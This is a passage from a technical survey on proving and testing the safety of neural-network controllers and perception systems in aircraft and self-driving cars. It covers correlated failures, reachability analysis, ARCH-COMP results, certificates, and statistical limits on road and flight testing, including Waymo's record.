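If two networks each fail once in a thousand images and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. Showing this directly takes about 3 million tests of the pair. If independence can be assumed, about 3,700 tests of each network are enough, even with the stricter confidence level that each test needs because there are two.

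Gottschalk and colleagues checked the assumption on networks that recognise handwritten characters and small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights, but even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. For two networks that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ gives

p(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a failure rate of p = 0.001 for each network and a correlation of ρ = 0.6, both networks fail together on about one image in 1,700. The second network prevents only 40% of the first one's failures, whereas it would prevent 99.9% if the failures were independent. The correlation comes from small academic tasks, where errors are far more common than one in a thousand, so it may be different for a real vehicle. The calculation still shows how much a safety argument depends on the correlation.

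Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of up to five networks with a loss that penalises shared errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Feeding the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but still didn't reduce testing as much as independent networks would allow.

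In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported that programs written separately to the same specification did not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts the accompanying theory, which explains that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of images show dense fog, and each of two neural networks fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each network then fails on one in a thousand images overall. Even if their errors within the fog are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all images, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two overall failure rates.

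Using different types of sensor helps, but they can share weaknesses. For example, radar and laser sensors may both miss stationary objects because their algorithms have trouble separating such objects from the background (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). Better networks may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

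A developer can use a statistical model that accounts for dependence between errors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes one, the beta-binomial model, which includes correlation between sensor errors. It also calls for an analysis of independence before dividing a safety target among several channels. But the developer still has to estimate the correlation, and confirming by tests alone that two networks rarely fail together takes the millions of joint tests that redundancy was meant to avoid.

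None of the 83 papers that Zhang and Li reviewed offered a defence against a single cause making several components fail together. Zhang and Li point out that DeepXplore, which relies on disagreement between networks, misses any case where a faulty sensor misleads all the networks in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions of a program can still be usefully more reliable than one when their failures are correlated. The gain is smaller than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would predict, and harder to prove.

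### Proofs about networks in combination

Provers generally accept one network at a time. The NN4Sys benchmark in the prover competition includes a learned index, which predicts where a database has stored a record. In the original two-stage design, the first network's prediction determines which of several second-stage networks runs next. Ladner and colleagues describe this structure as "inconvenient/unsupported to verify", so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the whole job. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gave the same reason five years earlier. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original two-stage design.

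The conventional code in ACAS Xu contains a similar switch, which picks one of 45 networks. The competition checks the networks one by one, so all 186 results would stay the same even if the code always picked the wrong network.

Some benchmark designers avoid the problem by building the other components into the network. In one benchmark on electric power grids, extra layers calculate whether the network's output breaks physical limits, because the older property format couldn't express the necessary trigonometry. This works for components that a designer can write as layers, but not for an operating system or a tracker with a long memory.

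Researchers at the University of York combined Marabou, a prover for neural networks, with Isabelle, a general proof assistant that handles the rest of the software. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, started from RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software in which every diagram has a precise mathematical meaning. The method applies to a controller that runs in regular cycles and whose output depends only on the current input. An engineer replaces this controller with a network and proves that the outputs of the new software never differ from those of the old by more than a constant ε. Attala demonstrated the method on the balance controller of a Segway robot and left full automation to future work.

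The method needs a conventional controller as its specification, so it suits networks that replace existing software but not those that recognise pedestrians. Its usefulness also depends on how the other parts respond to a small deviation. If a component brakes whenever a signal exceeds 0.5, a deviation of ε = 0.02 can turn 0.51 into 0.49 and cancel the braking.

Later proposals try to include perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) outlines a chain of contracts in which engineers verify each component, then each interface, and then each translation from a network's numbers into symbols that a planner can use. The paper is a research agenda, and its approach still needs perception components with guaranteed error bounds.

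Watson and colleagues used measured error rates instead of such a guarantee. They studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway and the direction it is pointing. For each true position, they counted how often the network gave each possible estimate, separately for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network estimated this correctly for 499 dark images but wrongly reported a heading error for 621. They combined these frequencies with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline.

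Over two stretches of 20 time steps each, with an aircraft that almost always starts centred and straight, the worst-case probability was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 30.7%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. To join stretches, Watson and colleagues use a probabilistic form of contract. If the first stretch fails with probability at most ε₁ and leaves the aircraft in a condition that the second one assumes, and the second fails with probability at most ε₂, then the probability of a failure in either is at most

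1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).

This bound grows quickly. Fifty stretches with a limit of 1% each give a total of nearly 40%.

The calculation treats the measured frequencies as the true ones, so its accuracy depends on the images used to measure them. It also assumes that each perception error depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current position, not on earlier errors. A smear on the lens could cause the same error at every step, which could make the real risk much higher than the calculated one.

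## Can the behaviour of the whole system be proved?

The taxiing study by Watson and colleagues produced a probability. A proof would have to show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway from every permitted starting position, whatever sequence of decisions the network makes. This is difficult because a network and the physical system it controls form a closed loop, in which each decision moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input. The properties that provers check for ACAS Xu concern only single decisions, and Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call them sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

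### Following every trajectory at once

The main method for closed loops is reachability analysis. Its aim is to find the reachable set, which contains all states the system can enter from a given set of starting states. Computing this set exactly is usually impossible, so a tool computes a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for each variable.
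2. Bound the network's outputs over the box, as provers do for a single network.
3. Put the box and the output bounds into the plant's equations of motion, and enclose all possible next states in a new box.
4. Check that the new box misses the unsafe region, and repeat from step 2.

If f gives the next state and N is the network, each enclosure R has to satisfy

Rₜ₊₁ ⊇ {f(x, N(x)) : x in Rₜ}.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the time period analysed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never enter that part of the enclosure. Tools therefore also run simulations to look for an actual failure.

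### Why the estimates grow

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and the lane's edges are 3 metres from the centre. Once a second, a network reads x and moves the vehicle sideways by u = −x/2, which halves its distance from the centre. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is therefore within 12.5 centimetres of it after three seconds.

By contrast, a tool that uses plain intervals finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. It then adds the two ranges and gets a next x between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit combines a vehicle on the far right with a steering command that the network gives only on the far left. The next two steps give limits of 2.25 and 3.375 metres, so by the third second the tool can no longer rule out that the vehicle leaves the lane.

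Splitting the range helps. If the tool analyses the two halves of the lane separately, the right half leads to values between −0.5 and 1 and the left half to values between −1 and 0.5. Together they cover −1 to 1, the same range as at the start, so repeating the step can't enlarge the range and the vehicle always stays within 1 metre of the centre. But the number of cells to analyse rises steeply with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 cells and one with twelve needs 10²⁴.

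Boxes also fit badly around sets that rotate. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. A tool that draws a new box around the previous one after every 45-degree turn ends up with a box 16 times too wide after a full circle, although the original square is back where it started. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) attributes its tool's slower results on a steered vehicle to this wrapping error. The tool took 79 seconds, while one with more flexible shapes took 13.

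The more flexible shapes record how the variables depend on each other. In the lane example, a tool that uses them would carry the formula u = −x/2 forward and find the correct range without splitting. It needs more computation per step, and it still has to approximate most networks and most equations of motion.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual comparison of such tools, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and most analyses cover between 1 and 10 seconds of operation. These are some of the results, with computing times:

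| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided | No result |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | No result |
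| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |

The quadrotor, a small drone with 12 state variables, has to climb about a metre and hold its altitude. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved that it does so for any starting position within 0.4 metres of a given point and any starting speed up to 0.4 metres per second in each direction. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the prover α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting position and speed was a hundred times smaller. All these proofs assume that the drone starts perfectly level and is not rotating, so they don't cover a drone that a gust has just tilted.

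In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it nears its target. Simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states computed by CORA grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement, in which both the speed and the distance are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. The starting set also leaves very little room for over-estimates, because at its corner nearest the target the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396. JuliaReach could prove the property after the range of starting speeds was halved.

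The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. One network learned by ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The other learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, which makes it less sensitive to small differences. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second, and two other tools verified only the second.

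A proof also depends on how the tool models the connection between network and plant. Three tools modelled the controller in the single-pendulum benchmark as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled continuous updates and found a violation. Both results can be correct because they apply to different systems.

Progress has been slow on the hardest cases. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier, and the returning tools' verdicts barely changed. The tool in *Closing the Loop* instead adds the equations of motion to the network as extra nodes, so that a prover can analyse several time steps together. In a version of the benchmarks where time advances in steps, this tool handled 10 of 12 problems but failed on the quadrotor and the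 docking spacecraft.

### Two aircraft and a pilot

One ARCH-COMP benchmark is VerticalCAS, a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu. It uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, to advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is already descending. It must be more than 100 feet from the intruder vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

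The pilot's response matters as much as the network. After an advisory to climb or stop descending, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. The full requirement covers every choice the pilot could make at every second, but the tools simplified it by fixing one rule. Either the pilot always picks the middle value, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Each check took less than half a second, with these results:

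| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

The verdict depends on the aircraft's initial descent rate and the strength of its response. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the network immediately advises a climb. With the middle response, the separation after one second is 129 − 22.5 + 9.39/2, or about 111.2 feet. It falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then rises. With the weakest response, it falls to 110.5 feet, then 100.1, then 97.7, which breaks the requirement. If the initial descent rate is 25.5 feet per second, even the middle response breaks the requirement, because the separation falls to 94.8 feet.

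In the refuted cases, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so the pilot can still avoid a collision by climbing. The proofs don't cover a pilot who responds strongly in one second and weakly in the next. That variation could lead the network to issue different advisories from those in either fixed scenario.

Julian and Kochenderfer, who created VerticalCAS, had analysed it much more broadly. They divided the possible encounters with an intruder in level flight into 653,600 cells and used a prover to find every advisory the networks could issue in each. This took 52.5 million queries but only about five and a half hours of processor time. They then followed the reachable cells until the set stopped changing, which makes the guarantee valid for unlimited time. They also varied how far the pilot's acceleration could depart from its nominal value:

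| Permitted departure (feet per second squared) | Guaranteed separation when the aircraft meet (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

When the pilot could react up to three seconds late, the analysis found possible near-collisions even at nominal accelerations. The pilot could still be following an old advisory when the network reversed it, and the network could then reverse again. A rule against repeated reversals removed the problem.

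The horizontal version, which is closer to ACAS Xu, was harder to prove safe. The proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the pilot's aircraft and 185 for the intruder, and it failed if either aircraft's turn rate differed even slightly from its nominal value. With new networks that alerted pilots more often, the proof held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for two aircraft of equal speed. In general, their method can't guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the pilot's aircraft, because the intruder could chase it.

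Assumptions about people limit what a worst-case proof can show. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* assumes that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A worst-case analysis would have to allow for a pilot who always does so, and no advisory could protect that pilot. The method therefore calculates the probability of a collision instead of trying to prove that one is impossible.

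### A network in place of the camera

All these controllers receive numbers such as distance and speed. If the controller uses a camera, reachability analysis also needs an equation that gives the possible images for each state of the world. Nobody has such an equation, just as nobody can define the set of images that a pedestrian detector might receive.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They studied a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing, and collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They used these images to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network (the generator) produces images and another tries to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading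 error, and two extra numbers for variations such as the visibility of the centreline markings.

Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of each grey image. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and tracked which cells the aircraft could reach. When the aircraft started on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there. A separate check was inconclusive for aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards.

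The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To test their realism, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a prover to find the closest generated image to each training image. The matches were mostly good, but all the training images came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They had also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator often produced faulty images near the limits. The proof therefore does not cover a wet runway at dusk, even if the controller would handle it well.

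Over-estimating the reachable set is a further problem. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the method to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not prove any of them safe. The cells are 60 centimetres long, but a car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels only 1.5 centimetres in the 0.05 seconds between control actions. After one step, part of the reachable set lies just inside the next cell, so the tool counts that whole cell as reachable. Over repeated steps, a car that is barely moving appears able to reach the obstacle before it stops.

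Treating several control steps as one large network and rounding to whole cells only at the end improved the result. Combining two steps proved 384 cells safe and combining three proved 2,669, but 3,868 remained undecided. Running the controller only five times a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5% but made the car brake slightly worse, so a design change that makes safety easier to prove can also make the system less safe.

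*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) solved the same problem completely by combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which works out the states from which a collision is possible. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. In roughly nine-tenths of the failing cells, even full braking from the start would be too late under the model's braking limits, so the network did not cause most of the failures. The analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time, or about six weeks on a single processor.

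The same researchers built a better stand-in for the camera in a colour version of the benchmark. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. They decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours. The images still measure only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator. The researchers also acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the stand-in to the camera.

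### Certificates

Engineers can avoid following trajectories if they find a certificate, a function whose value at each state can be used to prove a property of all later behaviour. They then need to prove only conditions on single steps, so errors do not accumulate over time.

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. In the simplest form given by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, it is a function B with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η, such that

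- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state,
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the next state.

B can be the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The vehicle starts within 1 metre, the unsafe region begins at 3 metres, and a vehicle within 1 metre is still within 1 metre a second later. With the thresholds γ = δ = 1 and η = 3, B therefore proves that the vehicle never leaves the lane.

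A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. In the lane example, V(x) = x² works, because halving x cuts V to a quarter. For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network as the certificate, sometimes together with the controller. A prover then looks for states that violate the conditions, and the training program uses these counterexamples to improve the network. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the provers used for this.

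The check is hardest close to the target, where the Lyapunov function barely decreases and a small over-estimate can hide the decrease. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) therefore describes a version of α,β-CROWN that favours splitting the region there. Including the prover's bounds in training can also help, as Shi (2024) showed in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* with a controller for a simplified, two-dimensional quadrotor. Compared with training on counterexamples, this made verification more than 11 times faster and enlarged the region with guaranteed stability by a factor of 164.

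For collision avoidance, part of the proof can be done without analysing the network. Earlier researchers proved that advisories within a certain envelope keep two aircraft apart indefinitely. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such results to reduce the closed-loop problem to checking whether a single network's advisories ever leave the envelope.

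Certificates depend on the model of the plant, because their conditions refer to the next state. Classical methods need explicit equations, and if these are only approximate, the certificate needs a margin. Suppose the equations predict that a vehicle's deviation of up to 1 metre will shrink to at most 50 centimetres after a second. If the real vehicle can end up 10 centimetres from its predicted position, the deviation could be 60 centimetres, which is still below 1 metre. With an error of 60 centimetres, the deviation could reach 110 centimetres and the proof would fail. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) approximates the plant with a neural network and derives a condition under which stability carries over to the true system.

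Alavi and colleagues use a simulator instead of equations. Their method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Many traffic networks behave this way, since extra cars on one road do not reduce the number on another. If the unsafe region also consists of values that are too high, checks at a limited number of points can cover every state in between. They certified a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, compared with 12 in the largest ARCH-COMP systems.

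Neural controllers often lack this property. If the lane controller overcorrected and moved the vehicle by −1.5x, a vehicle that started further to the right would end up further to the left, and the system would no longer be monotone. An engineer can embed such a system in a larger monotone one, but must know enough about the plant to separate the effects that raise each variable from those that lower it. The method's only information about the plant comes from the simulator, so its certificates are valid for the real system only if the simulator reproduces the plant correctly.

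## Can testing the whole system fill the gap?

Tests of the finished product on real roads or in real airspace use the real sensors, processor and surroundings, so they don't depend on a model of the vehicle. Testers also don't need to define a pedestrian, since anyone can recognise a collision. However, the amount of testing required makes this approach difficult.

### How long the tests would take

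A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p formula, supporting this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Ten thousand aircraft would need about 34 years.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours. If n copies run at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰/n hours, which is 1.14 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000.

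Developers can make a program more reliable by repairing it after each failure, but reaching the failure rate needed for flight control this way could take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repairs made in an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the curve they fitted, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight-control program that runs ten times a second would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of running to appear.

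Redundancy shortens the test only if the versions fail independently, and tests can't establish independence at such low failure rates. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of a thousand.

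According to Butler and Finelli, engineers can only relax the requirement to a failure rate that tests can confirm, or stop trying to measure the rate. Developers of conventional aviation software do the latter, since DO-178C relies on traced requirements, reviews and coverage instead of a measured failure rate. Most of these methods don't work for a neural network, so its developers need statistical evidence more, but it is no easier for them to get.

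Road vehicles have an easier target, because the usual benchmark is human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support various claims with 95% confidence. They used US rates for 2013:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
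|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The benchmark would change in the meantime. In 1994 the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, more than 50% higher than in 2013.

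The argument was old by then. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor a similar paper by Littlewood and Strigini.

### What Waymo's record supports

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, runs a taxi service without drivers and reports 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table.

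According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports 95% fewer, a reduction of 55, which implies about three instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate of these serious crashes is unlikely to exceed 13% of the estimated rate for human drivers.

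Outside researchers found much the same for the earlier part of the record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared 50 million driverless miles by Waymo with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes by automated cars, whereas many human drivers don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736 incidents, which involved several companies, only 22% would or might have been reported by this standard.

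On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but this figure is based on two crashes. Part of the difference in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

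The two analyses are strong evidence that these cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are about 70 times rarer than injuries. The formula requires 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles with one. Waymo's published comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, and the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average for all US roads, including rural highways that Waymo's taxis don't use.

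Waymo also changed the software during those miles. Strictly speaking, each new version is a new system whose mileage starts at zero. The cars have averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month since the end of 2024, so a version used for a month would have covered less than a twentieth of the distance needed to assess the death rate. Combining the miles from all versions is reasonable only if no update made the cars more dangerous.

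Nearly all of the evidence came after deployment. In 2020, when Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix, its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver. Teoh and colleagues give a rate of 4.6 crashes per million miles for human drivers in that area, which is about a third of a crash over that distance, so driving that far without a crash would have been almost no evidence of safety.

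A good average can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had already led the company to halt freeway rides in California once earlier that year.

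This is compatible with the crash figures. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways because the cars did not yet drive there without a human, so their results apply to a different operating domain. Injury counts also leave out cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, even if workers are nearby. The regulator acted on a few specific failures, long before such a hazard could have shown up in injury statistics.

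### Getting more from each test

Most miles are uneventful, and tests can leave them out. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a traffic situation and leave some of its values open, such as the speed and distance of a car that cuts in ahead. They run many versions of each scenario on a track or in a simulator, and weight the results by how often the situation occurs on the road:

failures per mile = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per mile × probability of failure per occurrence).

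Suppose another car cuts in front of an automated car once every 1,000 miles, and the automated car fails in one of every 10,000 cut-ins. It then fails this way once every 10 million miles. To support a claim that it fails no more often than that, engineers would need 30 million failure-free miles on the road, but only 30,000 failure-free tests of staged cut-ins.

The sum is too low if the list of scenarios is incomplete, because a situation nobody listed adds nothing to it. Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a blog post from 2015, gives the examples of a washed-out stretch of road and a bus with a person painted on its side. The engineers also need to measure how often each situation occurs, which takes a lot of ordinary driving.

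Importance sampling reduces the number of tests further by making dangerous versions of a scenario more common in the tests than on the road. If f(x) is the probability of version x on the road and g(x) its probability in the tests, each failure counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x). The estimated failure probability from n tests is

p ≈ (1/n) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over the failed tests.

Suppose the gap is shorter than 5 metres in one of every 10,000 cut-ins, and the car fails in half of these and in no others. The true failure probability is then one in 20,000. Engineers who sampled cut-ins as they occur on the road would need about 2 million tests to see 100 failures. If they make half of the tests short-gap ones, 400 tests are enough, because about 200 have a short gap and about 100 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/400, or one in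 20,000.

The engineers had to know in advance which conditions were dangerous. If the car also failed in one of every 1,000 cut-ins by white trucks at longer gaps, the 200 tests with longer gaps would probably miss the problem. If the car passed all 200, the engineers could conclude only that its failure rate at longer gaps is below about 1.5%, which is 300 times the rate they thought they had measured.

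Engineers who don't know which versions of a scenario are dangerous can use a program to search for them. After each simulated run, the program computes a score, such as the shortest distance between the two cars. It then changes the scenario to make the next score worse, much as an attacker changes an image to increase a network's loss. With five open values and 20 settings for each, a scenario has 3.2 million versions, and the search may reach a collision after trying a tiny share of them. But the number of collisions it finds is a poor guide to how often they would happen on the road, because the program looked for them on purpose. If the search finds none, it may still have missed a dangerous version.

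### How far to trust a simulator

These methods depend heavily on simulation because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions with real people. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers can simulate rare weather and crashes without risk, and repeat only the critical cases in physical tests, which are much more expensive. Simulation can also run faster than real time. At one ACAS Xu advisory per second, the 3 billion hours that aviation's target requires contain about 10¹³ advisories. A computer simulating a million advisories per second would finish in about four months.

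For a camera-based system, the simulator also has to produce what the sensors would record. Foretellix considers it fairly easy to describe a scenario with a truck on the left and a pedestrian stepping into the road, but hard to generate matching streams of camera and radar data. One compromise is to add an artificial pedestrian to a recording of a real trip. Realistic-looking images are not enough, because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, a "photo-realistic" image is not necessarily "real". A network may respond to noise patterns that people don't notice and that a graphics program leaves out.

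Engineers can measure the difference between the simulator and the track by repeating simulated tests on the track and comparing the outcomes. A failure that occurs only in the simulator wastes some of their time, but one that occurs only on the track is a danger the simulator missed. Engineers can't find these dangers by repeating only the tests that the car failed in the simulator, so they also have to repeat tests that it passed.

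The 3/p formula limits how much such checks can show. If engineers repeat on the track 300 tests that the system passed in simulation, and it fails none of them, the result supports the claim that fewer than 1% of simulated passes are wrong. To support a failure rate of one in a billion, the simulator would need a far lower rate of wrong passes, and confirming that rate would take about as many real tests as the simulator was supposed to replace. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to models of how program versions fail together. Engineers can test such a model only where failures are fairly common, and have to extrapolate to the rates that matter.

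### Starting with the whole system

Even with an imperfect simulator, system tests can show which network errors matter, and only a few errors do. Suppose a detector processes ten images per second and makes an error in one of every 1,000 images. It then makes 36 errors an hour. If the car crashes once in a million hours, at most one error in 36 million causes a crash.

A network's error rate may be a poor predictor of how the whole system performs. The ACAS Xu networks often disagree with the table when a manoeuvre is needed, but in simulation, closely related networks led to about as many near-collisions as the table did. An aircraft can often avoid a collision by more than one manoeuvre, and a new advisory a second later may correct a poor one. Conversely, a detector's average error rate doesn't show whether its misses come in runs long enough to cause a crash.

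Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose to analyse and test the system first and then examine its learned parts. If the car brakes the same way for vans and trucks, an engineer can ignore the detector's mistaking one for the other. System tests might show that missing a pedestrian 100 metres away has no effect, but that missing one within 40 metres for half a second leads to a collision. The second finding gives the engineer a much more precise requirement for the detector than "detect pedestrians", and nobody could have obtained it by studying the network alone.

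To use such requirements in a safety argument, engineers have to connect the levels. Bensalem and colleagues suggest choosing the kind of guarantee according to how failures are related. If the detector fails independently of other components, its average failure rate over all inputs is enough. If fog affects the detector and the laser sensor together, engineers need a guarantee for the particular input, because an average doesn't show that both are failing at the same moment. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics for combining these guarantees to future work.

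The main objection to starting with the system is that engineers may be unable to trace a failure to a cause they can correct. When the braking controller locks the wheels on a wet road, they can measure the valves and replace the slow one. When an automated car enters a closed lane, the cause could be a detector that missed the cones, an outdated map or a planner that misjudged the free space. Engineers can replay the recorded data through each of these components to find where the error began, but not if a single network turns images directly into steering commands.

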